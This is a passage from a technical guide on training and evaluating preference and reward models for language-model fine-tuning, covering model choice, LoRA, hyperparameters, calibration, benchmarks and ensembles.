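However, the classifier's prediction can depend on which answer comes first. The transformer works from left to right, so the second answer's tokens can draw on the first answer but not the other way round, and nothing in the network guarantees that swapping the answers will flip the prediction. Training on every pair in both orders reduces this inconsistency, but to remove it, the developer has to run the classifier in both orders and average the results. If the forgetful goldfish gets 62% when it comes first and 54% when it comes second, the final prediction is 58%. Swapped copies don't help train a scorer, because they give exactly the same loss as the originals.

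The computation a pairwise classifier needs is manageable for two answers but becomes a serious obstacle for many. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 passes, each over a text about twice as long as a scorer would need. A knockout tournament takes only 15 comparisons, but if the preferences contain a cycle, the winner may depend on how the answers are paired. Pairwise classifiers are therefore better suited to estimating how often one system would beat another than to choosing among many answers.

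### Writing a verdict

A language model can also judge in words. It gets the prompt and both answers, usually writes out some reasoning, and ends with a verdict. Developers may use an ordinary chat model for this, or train one with reinforcement learning that rewards verdicts matching the votes.

Writing takes far more computation than scoring, because the model has to run again for every token. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains judges of how well AI systems use software tools, generated 8 outputs of up to 4,096 tokens each for each of 128 queries before every update. That is up to about 4.2 million tokens per update, while a scorer would generate none.

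To get a probability from a written verdict, a developer can look up the probability that the model assigned to the final word, or collect many verdicts and count them. Asking for marks instead does not help much. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, language models rated answers from 1 to 10 and often gave the same mark to several of the four answers to a prompt. Verdicts can also vary between runs and with the order of the answers. When *Skywork-Reward-V2* used language models to label its data, it shuffled the order and combined several verdicts from several models.

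The comparisons in *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggest that writing out a verdict helps on some tasks and not on others. On a benchmark of Arena votes, the paper's best scorer trained without relabelled data, an 8-billion-parameter model, agreed with 77.3% of votes. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7%, and J1, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to write verdicts, agreed with 66.3%. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter version of J1 raised its agreement only from 60.3% to 60.6%. On JudgeBench, however, which has difficult problems with a correct answer, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% and the Skywork scorer 80.0%.

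Working through a proof helps to find mistakes in it, but reasoning doesn't reveal whether strangers like a poem. The judges in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025. Reasoning models have become much stronger since then, so their lead on problems with a correct answer has probably grown. A written verdict is worth generating when checking correctness takes work or when people want to see the reasons.

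### Choosing a starting model

Malik and colleagues trained 120 scorers with different starting models, data and settings, and found that the starting model's stage of training made a large difference to accuracy. The best scorer built on the purely pretrained Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9% on their benchmark, while starting from the chat version gave 72.8%. The same switch raised the average for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 68.2% to 73.3%.

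Increasing the model size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added only 3.3 points for the chat version of Llama. A 70-billion-parameter scorer built on an early stage of Tülu 3 reached 72.2%, slightly below the smaller Llama. Malik and colleagues tried fewer settings on the large models, so the benefit of size may be somewhat greater than these results suggest. Even so, testing two or three starting models of moderate size looks like a better use of a limited budget than training one very large scorer.

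A scorer also inherits its starting model's strengths. Scorers built on Qwen's chat model were the best at mathematics, ahead of even the 70-billion-parameter scorers. Scorers also ranked text from their starting model's family a little higher than other scorers did. An ensemble whose members all start from the same model would share this bias.

The best starting model for predicting votes can be a poor one for training a policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their scorers as reward models for a Tülu policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks before reinforcement learning. Scorers from the policy's own family raised that average to about 60 if they were trained on similar prompts and had not been deliberately made worse. Scorers built on Llama's chat model had higher benchmark results but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. The experiment covered a single policy, so the gap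 may be a different size for others, but the result is a good reason to build a reward model from the same family as the policy.

A developer can also start from an existing reward model and continue training it on their own votes. *RewardUQ* found that this helps most when the developer freezes the network and trains only a small part on top. The developer has to check that the existing model was not trained on the test votes.

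### Size and data in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* offers the clearest recent evidence on size because it trained models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs. Its four scorers built on Qwen 3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, averaged 70.9%, 75.2%, 77.8% and 79.3% over seven benchmarks. Each step up in size brought a smaller gain. The 8-billion-parameter scorer built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8%, so here too the choice of starting model mattered more than doubling the size.

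The previous best open reward model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%, less than the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes the difference to its data. The developers began with 40 million pairs from public collections. People checked a small set using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more pairs using the checked ones as examples. After each round, the developers looked for new pairs similar to those the current scorer got wrong. They then extended the process to millions of pairs with automatic checks, which mostly tested whether labels agreed with scorers from the earlier rounds.

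In a test of a single round, the human part of this process accounted for most of the improvement. Labels from language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, labels from people who saw only the conversation raised it by 0.4, and labels from people who followed the full procedure with tools raised it by 3.2. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the first model. In an early version of the project, about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter scorer to beat the previous best. Adding rejected pairs with their labels swapped also helped, raising the 8-billion-parameter Llama scorer from 85.8% to 88.6%.

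This method calls for some caution when the goal is to predict raw votes, because it keeps only pairs on which the judges agree, which has the same drawback as discarding disputed pairs. Most of the benchmarks would not reveal the problem because they measure whether the model picks the better answer.

### Full fine-tuning or LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the network. This gives training the most freedom, but the usual optimiser, AdamW, stores two extra numbers for every weight, so training a large network takes a lot of memory.

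LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. The weights of each layer form tables of numbers, or matrices. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) writes the correction to a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns as

$$\Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. A correction of rank 96 has about 0.8 million, or 5% as many. A correction of this form can't represent every possible change to the matrix, but fine-tuning seems to need only fairly simple changes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* used rank 256 and expected results close to full fine-tuning, on the strength of earlier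 work in which much lower ranks were sufficient.

With an adapter, training can fit on a single graphics card. *AdaJudge* (2026) trained scorers with up to 8 billion parameters using rank 96. The longest run took 10.8 hours and used at most 33 gigabytes of memory, including some extra layers that an ordinary scorer wouldn't need. The new score layer is tiny and starts from random values, so it makes sense to train it in full alongside the adapter, as *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) did.

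Freezing the network and training only the part that produces the score takes the least compute. *OR Else* did this with a one-billion-parameter network, training a two-layer head with about one million weights on 8,000 pairs. However, the head can only use information already in the frozen vectors. In *RewardUQ*, methods with a frozen network did worse than LoRA when they started from a general-purpose model, and much better when they started from a finished reward model.

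For a few tens of thousands of votes, LoRA is probably the best place to start. It also suits ensembles because several adapters can share one copy of the large network. Full fine-tuning makes more sense with millions of votes and enough hardware to train the whole network.

### Learning rate, batch size and passes over the data

Fine-tuning needs small steps, because large ones can damage what the network learned in pretraining. The more of the network a developer trains, the smaller the steps usually are. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which trained several kinds of text scorer, also chose lower learning rates for larger models. Recent recipes differ by a factor of 100:

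| Recipe | What it trained | Learning rate | Passes over the data | Pairs per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Scorer with 72 billion parameters | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 | 256 |
| *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* | Scorer with 8 billion parameters | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 | 128 |
| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* | LoRA adapter and score layer | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2 | 16 per device |
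| *OR Else* | Small head on a frozen network | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3 | 8 |

*AdaJudge* used between $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$ for its adapters, which fits the pattern.

The best batch size depends on how many votes there are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* increased its batch size from 256 pairs per update to 10,240, which reduced computation by about 35% with no loss of quality. With 26 million pairs, the larger batch size still gives more than 2,500 updates in one pass. With the 61,100 training pairs from UltraFeedback, it would give six, which is far too few, while a batch size of 256 gives about 240.

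The number of passes over the data is the most disputed setting. The basic recipe took shape between 2019 and 2022, and the habit of making a single pass dates from the end of that period. Lambert still describes one pass as the most common practice, used to avoid overfitting. The loss on a single vote keeps falling as the margin grows, so a model that has memorised a vote can keep raising its confidence without limit, even if the voter was careless. Even one pass can involve repetition, because if each prompt has four answers and the data includes all six pairs, the model sees every answer three times.

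Newer evidence on how many passes to make over the training data is mixed. *Nemotron-Cascade* tried longer training but got its best results with one pass, as did *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which trained scorers on ratings of five separate qualities, made two passes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* also stopped after two, down from four in an earlier project, because its reward model had mostly stopped improving.

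Malik and colleagues varied the number of passes and the learning rate together, and found that a second pass can help when the learning rate is low and hurt when it is high, which helps to explain the disagreement. With a Tülu model and a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the average score was 60.0% after one pass, 63.5% after two and 61.9% after three. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, it was 55.6% after one pass and fell with each further pass, to 49.8% after three.

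A preference model can become overconfident before its accuracy falls. A developer can set aside some of the training votes, save the model after each pass through the rest, and keep the version with the lowest log loss on the votes set aside. If that loss rises while accuracy stays level, the model probably still ranks the answers correctly but has become overconfident.

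## Testing a preference model on votes it has not seen

If a developer uses a set of votes to decide when to stop training, those votes no longer give a fair test, because the developer kept whichever version of the model happened to do best on them. The final test needs votes that the developer has not used for training or for choosing between versions.

### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that won the vote. With 1,000 pairs, its margin of error is about three percentage points. Accuracy counts a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%. Suppose two models each pick the winner in 70% of pairs, but one always gives its choice a 70% chance and the other always gives it 99%. Their log losses, where lower is better, are 0.61 and 1.39. Always predicting 50% would give 0.69, so the second model's probabilities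 are too inaccurate to use.

Log loss penalizes this overconfidence, but a high log loss can mean that the model ranks answers badly or only that it is overconfident. It can also depend heavily on a few pairs. One wrong prediction made with 99.9% confidence adds 6.9 to the total loss, about as much as ten predictions of 50%. Because the lowest possible log loss depends on how much the voters disagree, it is only useful for comparing models on the same votes.

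Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and what actually happens. To measure it, a developer sorts the test pairs into groups with similar predictions and compares the average prediction in each group with the share the model got right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n} \, |\text{share right}_m - \text{average prediction}_m|$$

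Here $n_m$ is the number of pairs in group $m$, and $n$ is the total. In this invented test of 1,000 pairs, each prediction is the probability that the model gave to the answer it favoured:

| Pairs | Average prediction | Share right | Added to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.55 | 54% | 0.003 |
| 300 | 0.65 | 62% | 0.009 |
| 200 | 0.77 | 70% | 0.014 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 78% | 0.024 |

The last group has a gap of 0.12 and makes up a fifth of the pairs, so it adds 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, bringing the total to 0.050. The model is overconfident, and more so at higher confidence. A simple fix is to divide every margin by a constant. Dividing by 1.5 would cut the error to about 0.016 without changing which answer the model scores higher in any pair. The developer should choose the constant using votes outside the test set.

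A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful, since a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an error of zero. Errors can also cancel within a group, for instance if the model is overconfident about poems and underconfident about code. It is safest to report all three measures and to repeat the calibration test for each important type of prompt.

### Why each pair counts twice

Many datasets store the winning answer first. If a developer measures calibration using the predicted probability that the first answer wins, that answer wins 100% of the time in every group of predictions, so a sensible prediction of 70% looks 30 points too low.

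*RewardUQ* therefore includes every pair in both orders. A 90% prediction that A beats B also counts as a 10% prediction that B beats A, with the outcome reversed. In the example, the 200 confident pairs produce 200 predictions averaging 0.90, of which 78% come true, and 200 averaging 0.10, of which 22% come true. Each group has a gap of 0.12 and makes up a tenth of the doubled test, so together they still add 0.024. The margin of error should still be based on 1,000 pairs, because the duplicates add no new evidence.

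When *RewardUQ* tested models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters this way, all the calibration errors were below 0.1. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, and those further from 50% were slightly overconfident. But the test used RewardBench, whose labels mark the better answer rather than a voter's choice. A model that correctly predicts that 80% of voters will prefer an answer would look underconfident if the benchmark's label always matched the majority's choice.

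### Scores on human votes and on benchmarks

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes 16,038 pairs with human votes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 21 models on these pairs. Eighteen predicted fewer than 65% of the votes. The best, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen 3, predicted 70.6%. The version built on Llama 3.1, which is not in the list, reached 77.3%. The noise ceiling for these votes is unknown, but it is surely well below 100%.

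| Test | What the labels record | Guessing | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen 3, 8B) | GPT-4o | QRM-Gemma-2 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Human votes | 50% | 70.6% | 67.7% | 52.3% |
| PPE Correctness | Whether the answer is right | 50% | 75.1% | 67.1% | 54.8% |
| JudgeBench | Whether the answer is right | 50% | 73.4% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | Which of four answers is acceptable | 25% | 78.2% | 64.9% | 76.7% |

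QRM-Gemma-2 scores nearly as high as the Skywork scorer on RewardBench 2, but it predicts human votes only slightly better than chance. GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, scores lower than QRM-Gemma-2 on RewardBench 2 but predicts human votes more accurately.

*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on 891 Arena pairs, excluding ties. A proprietary model picked the response the human voter preferred in about 75% of pairs, and a public model did so in about 62%. Both did best on mathematics, at 88% and 71%, and the public model scored 57% on coding. The mathematics figures are based on 120 pairs, so they could easily be off by six points or more.

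RewardBench 2 labels answers by a different method in each of six areas, without using human preference votes. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of its prompts from previously unpublished real conversations. For factual questions, they kept a label only if two language models agreed on it. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, they used programs to check whether the answer complied. For mathematics, they took a majority vote among generated answers and then verified the items by hand. For safety, they combined written criteria, GPT-4o's judgements and a manual check. For the "focus" area, they produced deliberately off-topic answers by having a model answer a slightly altered prompt. The last area, ties, has questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

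In most areas, the model has to score one good answer above three bad ones. A model that is right on 94% of pairs would succeed on only about 83% of these questions if its errors were independent. The best model that Malik and colleagues list, the Llama-based Skywork scorer, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on focus but 66.3% on precise instructions. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) still gave 84% as the top score.

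### Whether a higher score means a better policy

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts well how it will perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had a Tülu model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Most of the seven tests measure knowledge, mathematics, code or following instructions, so the correlation is little evidence that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model picks answers that people would vote for.

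For reinforcement learning, the benchmark is mainly useful for identifying bad reward models. In the experiment with 17 reward models described earlier, those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward model suited the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. Wang and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when they trained the same policy with three reward models. ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the three, 66.5%, but produced the policy with the lowest score on the chat test MT-Bench.

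A developer choosing a reward model can therefore use a benchmark to throw out the weak candidates, but has to train policies with the rest to find the best one.

### New topics and newer answers

A random test set contains the same kinds of prompts and answers as the training set, so it measures how well a model predicts votes on familiar material. To test a model on a new topic, such as medicine, a developer can leave all the medical votes out of training and test on them. Accuracy may drop partly because medical questions are harder, so the developer can train a second model that includes some of the medical votes and compare both models on the rest. The difference in accuracy shows how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

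Rankings of preference models can change a lot on a new topic. In *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling conversations, the Llama-based Skywork scorer that led RewardBench 2 was right on 73% of pairs. The Skywork version built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got 84%, and even the 0.6-billion-parameter version got 76%. *Open Rubric System* (2026) found an even bigger failure in LDL-Reward-Gemma-2, a 27-billion-parameter model. It predicts 62% of the votes in PPE overall but only 43% of the Chinese ones. It agreed with only 30% of human judgements on a private set of writing tasks, where reversing its predictions would have made them much more accurate.

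Answers change too, because developers keep releasing better language models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects judges, using difficult mathematics problems. They divided nine language models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. They trained judges on pairs of answers from the same model, one right and one wrong. All nine judges trained on the weak group's answers were less accurate on the strong group's answers.

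Unfamiliarity caused part of that drop, since training on the strong group's answers always helped, by up to 7.6 points. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. The retrained judges did almost as well on the old answers as the judges they replaced, and sometimes better. Nearly all judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, which is one more reason to keep all votes on a prompt in the same split. These judges wrote out verdicts about correctness, so the size of the effect may differ for scorers trained on votes. The test is easy to copy with dated votes by training on the older ones and testing on the newest.

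Judges that read both answers at once can also be tested by swapping the order of the answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) runs its text-writing judges on both orders and averages the results, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%. A stricter rule, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, would give that judge 0%.

### Rewordings that should not matter

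A preference model may rely on details that have nothing to do with quality. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by altering RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The changes include paraphrasing the text, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation, and renaming variables in code. They generally apply to both answers, so that neither gains an advantage.

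All ten leading models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy when they changed the pairs, and some fell below 50% on some of the changes. The model that was best on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. One change exposed a flaw in RewardBench, whose mathematics pairs always put the right answer in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

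They also trained their own scorers, one in the standard way and one with a penalty for giving a paraphrase a different score. For an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the penalty is

$$\alpha \, (s_y - s_{\tilde{y}})^2$$

where the constant $\alpha$, usually 10, sets its strength.

| Type of prompt | Standard, original pairs | Standard, altered pairs | With penalty, original pairs | With penalty, altered pairs |
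|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowers results by a few points on the original pairs and raises them by three to four on the altered ones, except in safety. Some of the alterations are artificial, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program. Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard scorer's results by 5 to 12 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of ordinary variation in wording.

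The effect of this on policies is less clear. Wu and colleagues used the two scorers to pick the best of 64 answers, and a language model judge preferred the penalised scorer's choices in up to 59% of cases. But *Reward Auditor* (2025) found no significant correlation between a reward model's loss of accuracy on altered inputs and the win rate of the policy trained with it. The reported correlation of −0.26 and p-value of 0.47 imply a sample of only about ten models, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

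A developer can test a preference model's consistency without collecting new votes, by rewording the test pairs and counting how often the model's favoured answer changes. This test should supplement accuracy because, as *RMGAP* (2026) points out, a model can identify the best answer and still rank the answers inconsistently when the wording changes.

### How finely to read a score

Most tests require the model to prefer one answer, so they don't show how it scores two equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues measured this for four popular reward models on the RewardBench 2 questions that have several correct answers. They counted two scores as equal if the difference was less than 10% of the spread of scores for that question. The models scored a correct answer clearly above a wrong one 93–99% of the time, but gave two correct answers equal scores only 35–45% of the time.

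One example is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. An early Skywork model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly lower than the score for a wrong answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 18 means that about one reader in 66 million would prefer Farah.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose scoring each answer several times with random parts of the network switched off, then grouping answers whose scores do not reliably differ. For the early Skywork model, this raised the share of equally good answers with equal scores from 42% to 53%, while its success at separating right answers from wrong ones fell only from 99% to 97%. For another model, GRM, the share of equally good answers with equal scores rose from 41% to 79%, but its success at separating right answers from wrong ones fell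 from 97% to 83%.

Their argument applies more strongly to reward models than to vote predictors. Djokovic and Farah are equally correct answers, but voters might still favour the more famous name, and a vote predictor should reflect that. The calibration test can show whether small margins predict votes. A margin of 0.2 predicts a 55% win rate, and distinguishing that from a coin flip takes nearly 400 pairs with margins of about that size. Without such a test, it is safer to treat small margins as ties.

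### A checklist for a reported accuracy figure

1. Check what the labels record. Accuracy on correct answers says little about accuracy on votes.
2. Find the score for guessing, which depends on the number of answers, and check whether the test leaves out ties.
3. Compare the figure with the noise ceiling and with the accuracy of always picking the longer answer.
4. Count the pairs. With 200 of them, 70% could easily be 64% or 76%.
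5. Look for overlap with the training data. The makers of one popular training set had to remove 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).
6. Look for results on new topics, newer models' answers and reworded pairs.
7. If anyone will use the probabilities or the size of the margins, ask for log loss and calibration on votes as well.

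## Building an ensemble and combining its predictions

Averaging the predictions of several preference models improves them only if the models make different mistakes. Five identical models would take five times as much compute as one and predict the same votes. A developer therefore has to find ways to make the models differ without using too much compute, and choose a rule for combining their predictions.

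### Why averaging helps

Take one pair of answers, and suppose that each member's margin equals the ideal margin plus an error. The errors are zero on average and have variance $s^2$, which is their average squared size. The errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. To find the variance of the average of $n$ errors, add up the covariances of all $n^2$ combinations of members and divide by $n^2$. Each of the $n$ members combined with itself contributes $s^2$, and each of the other $n(n-1)$ combinations contributes $\rho s^2$, so the result is

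$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\rho s^2}{n^2} = \rho s^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{n}$$

With $s^2 = 1$, this gives:

| Members | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Extra members shrink only the second term of the formula. Five members remove 64% of the error variance when the correlation is 0.2, but only 16% when it is 0.8. Two members with a correlation of 0.2 do better than a thousand with a correlation of 0.8, so it is usually better to make the members more different before adding more of them.

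The formula leaves out any error that all the members share. If every member overrates the longer answer by $b$, the ensemble's average squared error is $b^2$ plus the variance above, and adding members does not change $b$.

The same reasoning shows why disagreement among the members can be a misleading measure of the ensemble's error. The expected variance among their margins is $(1-\rho)s^2$. At a correlation of 0.8, this variance is only 0.2, although the averaged prediction has an error variance of 0.84. At a correlation of 0.2, the variance among the members rises to 0.8, but their average is much more accurate.

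A less accurate model can still be worth adding if its errors are different enough from those of the other members. If one member has an error variance of 1, another has 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their equally weighted average has a variance of 0.89, which is better than either member alone. If the correlation is 0.8, the average has a variance of 1.32, and dropping the weaker member would be better. Giving the weaker member less weight helps, but even with the best weights, including it is useful only if the correlation is below the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 0.71. Developers can choose weights using votes outside the training and test sets, though equal weights are probably safer when there are few such votes.

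The log loss of the averaged probability is also never higher than the average of the members' log losses. If one member gives the actual vote a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%, their losses are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. The averaged probability of 70% has a loss of 0.36. An ensemble can still do worse than its best member, as it does here, but a developer rarely knows in advance which member will be best on a given vote.

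### Ways to make members differ

The simplest method is to train the same network several times on the same votes with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting weights of the score layer and the order of the votes. Developers can also vary the training settings. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) gave their reward models slightly different learning rates and dropout rates. They also tried starting the models from different checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points during its earlier fine-tuning.

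Ensemble members can differ widely even when their accuracy on familiar data is nearly the same. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every network with five seeds on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Within each set of 25, accuracy on familiar test data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on both tasks that used preference votes, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

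Training members on different votes also makes them differ. In bootstrapping, each member trains on a random sample the same size as the original dataset, drawn with replacement, so some votes repeat and only about 63% of the original votes appear. This makes the members differ more but gives each one less to learn from. Dividing the votes into five folds and leaving out a different fold for each member leaves out less data, since every member sees 80% of the votes. It also gives the developer a prediction for every vote from a member that did not train on it. In both methods, all votes on the same prompt should stay together, as in the split between training and test votes.

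Full networks take a lot of compute, so many developers train only a small part of each member. *RewardUQ* lists several projects that put separate small heads on one pretrained network. The network runs once for each answer, and every head computes a score from the same vector. A hundred heads take little more compute than one, but any information missing from the frozen network's vector is unavailable to all of them.

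How much the heads differ also depends on their type. A linear head on fixed vectors has essentially one best setting for a given set of votes, so linear heads that differ only in their seeds become more alike the longer they train. Heads with a hidden layer can settle on different solutions. *RewardUQ* also penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. This should keep the heads different where the votes provide little information, which is where a developer most wants to see disagreement.

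Separate LoRA adapters are a compromise between separate heads and fully fine-tuned copies of the network. Each adapter changes how the network represents the text, so the ensemble members can differ more than heads can. Compared with full copies, adapters mainly save memory. A network with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so five fully fine-tuned copies need about 80 gigabytes. If each adapter is 5% of the network's size, one shared copy and five adapters need about 20 gigabytes. Scoring an answer still takes one pass through the network for each adapter.

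The easiest method to set up is dropout, which Viswanathan and colleagues used to group answers. It randomly switches off parts of the network on each pass over an answer, and each pass acts as one member of the ensemble. Since all the passes use the same trained weights, they are likely to share most of their errors.

Networks from different pretraining runs share much less. Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the random seed between runs, which gave each network different starting weights and a different sample of text. Ensembles of reward models built on these networks did better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. However, pretraining costs too much for almost anyone working with large networks to use this method.

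Using different model families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, is a cheaper way to get the same benefit, because other companies have already paid for the pretraining. The families also differ in architecture and in how they split text into tokens. Scorers tend to slightly favour text from their own family, so mixing families should cancel some of that bias. But the members can still share any bias in the votes.

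| How members differ | Cost of an extra member | Likely difference between members |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | One more pass through the same network, with no extra training | Very small |
| Heads on a frozen network | Almost nothing | Small, because all heads use the same vectors |
| LoRA adapters | A short training run, a little memory and one more pass | Small to moderate |
| Seeds, with full fine-tuning | A full training run and another network in memory | Small to moderate |
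| Resampled votes | The same as for the underlying method | Somewhat larger, but each member sees fewer different votes |
| Model families | A training run and another network in memory | Large |
| Pretraining runs | Pretraining another network from scratch | Large |

The column on differences is only a rough ranking, because the actual correlations depend on the votes and on the answers being scored. For most projects, training one adapter on each of two or three model families seems like a better use of compute than training ten seeds of a single network.

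### The arbitrary constant in every score

Raw scores from different ensemble members can't be compared directly. Votes only compare answers to the same prompt, so a model can add 5 to its scores for every answer to a poetry prompt and subtract 3 from its scores for every answer to a tax law question without changing its predictions or its training loss. The votes don't determine these constants, and each member ends up with different ones.

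In this example, three members score two answers to one prompt:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Margin (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Member 2 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Member 3 | −3.0 | −2.8 | −0.2 |

Members 1 and 2 agree perfectly, since both give A a 69% chance of winning. Comparing only their scores for A, 1.2 and 6.2, would wrongly suggest that they disagree strongly.

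The mean is safe when comparing answers to one prompt, because the constants add the same amount to every answer's mean. Here A's mean is 1.47 and B's is 1.00, and the difference of 0.47 is the mean of the three margins. The minimum is unsafe because member 3 gives both answers their lowest scores only because of its constant, and B wins because member 3 scores it slightly higher. The median has the same problem, since it always comes from member 1 here. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that median and minimum scores are meaningless if members have different constants. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean is also unsafe, because the constants inflate the standard deviation.

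One remedy is to change the loss so that training settles the constant. Eisenstein and colleagues penalise the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, and *RewardUQ* uses the same kind of penalty:

$$L = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}}) + \eta \, (s_{\text{winner}} + s_{\text{loser}})^2$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive number. Changing the constant does not affect the first term, so training can set it to make the second term zero. In the example, members 1 and 2 have a margin of 0.8, so they would both score A at 0.4 and B at −0.4. Member 3 would score A at −0.1 and B at 0.1. The minimum is now −0.1 for A and −0.4 for B, so A wins.

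The penalty acts only on the training pairs, so the members may still use somewhat different constants on unfamiliar prompts. It also pulls the two scores in every pair towards an average of zero, even if both answers are excellent or both are terrible, so these scores are unsuitable for comparing answers to different prompts.

The other remedy works on models that are already trained. For a single pair, the developer can compare the members' margins or probabilities, in which the constants cancel. To choose among many answers, the developer can pick one reference answer to the prompt and subtract each member's score for it from that member's other scores. Pairwise classifiers don't need any of this because they produce probabilities directly. Reward models trained on marks for single answers don't need it either, since the marks fix the scale.

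Members can also differ in how widely they spread their scores. An overconfident member has larger margins, so it has too much influence on an average of margins. Dividing each member's margins by its own calibration constant before combining them fixes this. The correction matters most when the members come from different model families.

### Rules for combining the members

Suppose five ensemble members score three answers to the same prompt. Each number below is an answer's margin over the same reference answer. Member 5 scores answers differently from the other four.

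| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Member 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Member 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Member 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Member 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 1.00 | **1.50** | 1.30 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.90 | **1.50** |
| Minimum | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0.92 | 0.80 | **1.01** |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | **0.84** | 0.09 | 0.73 |

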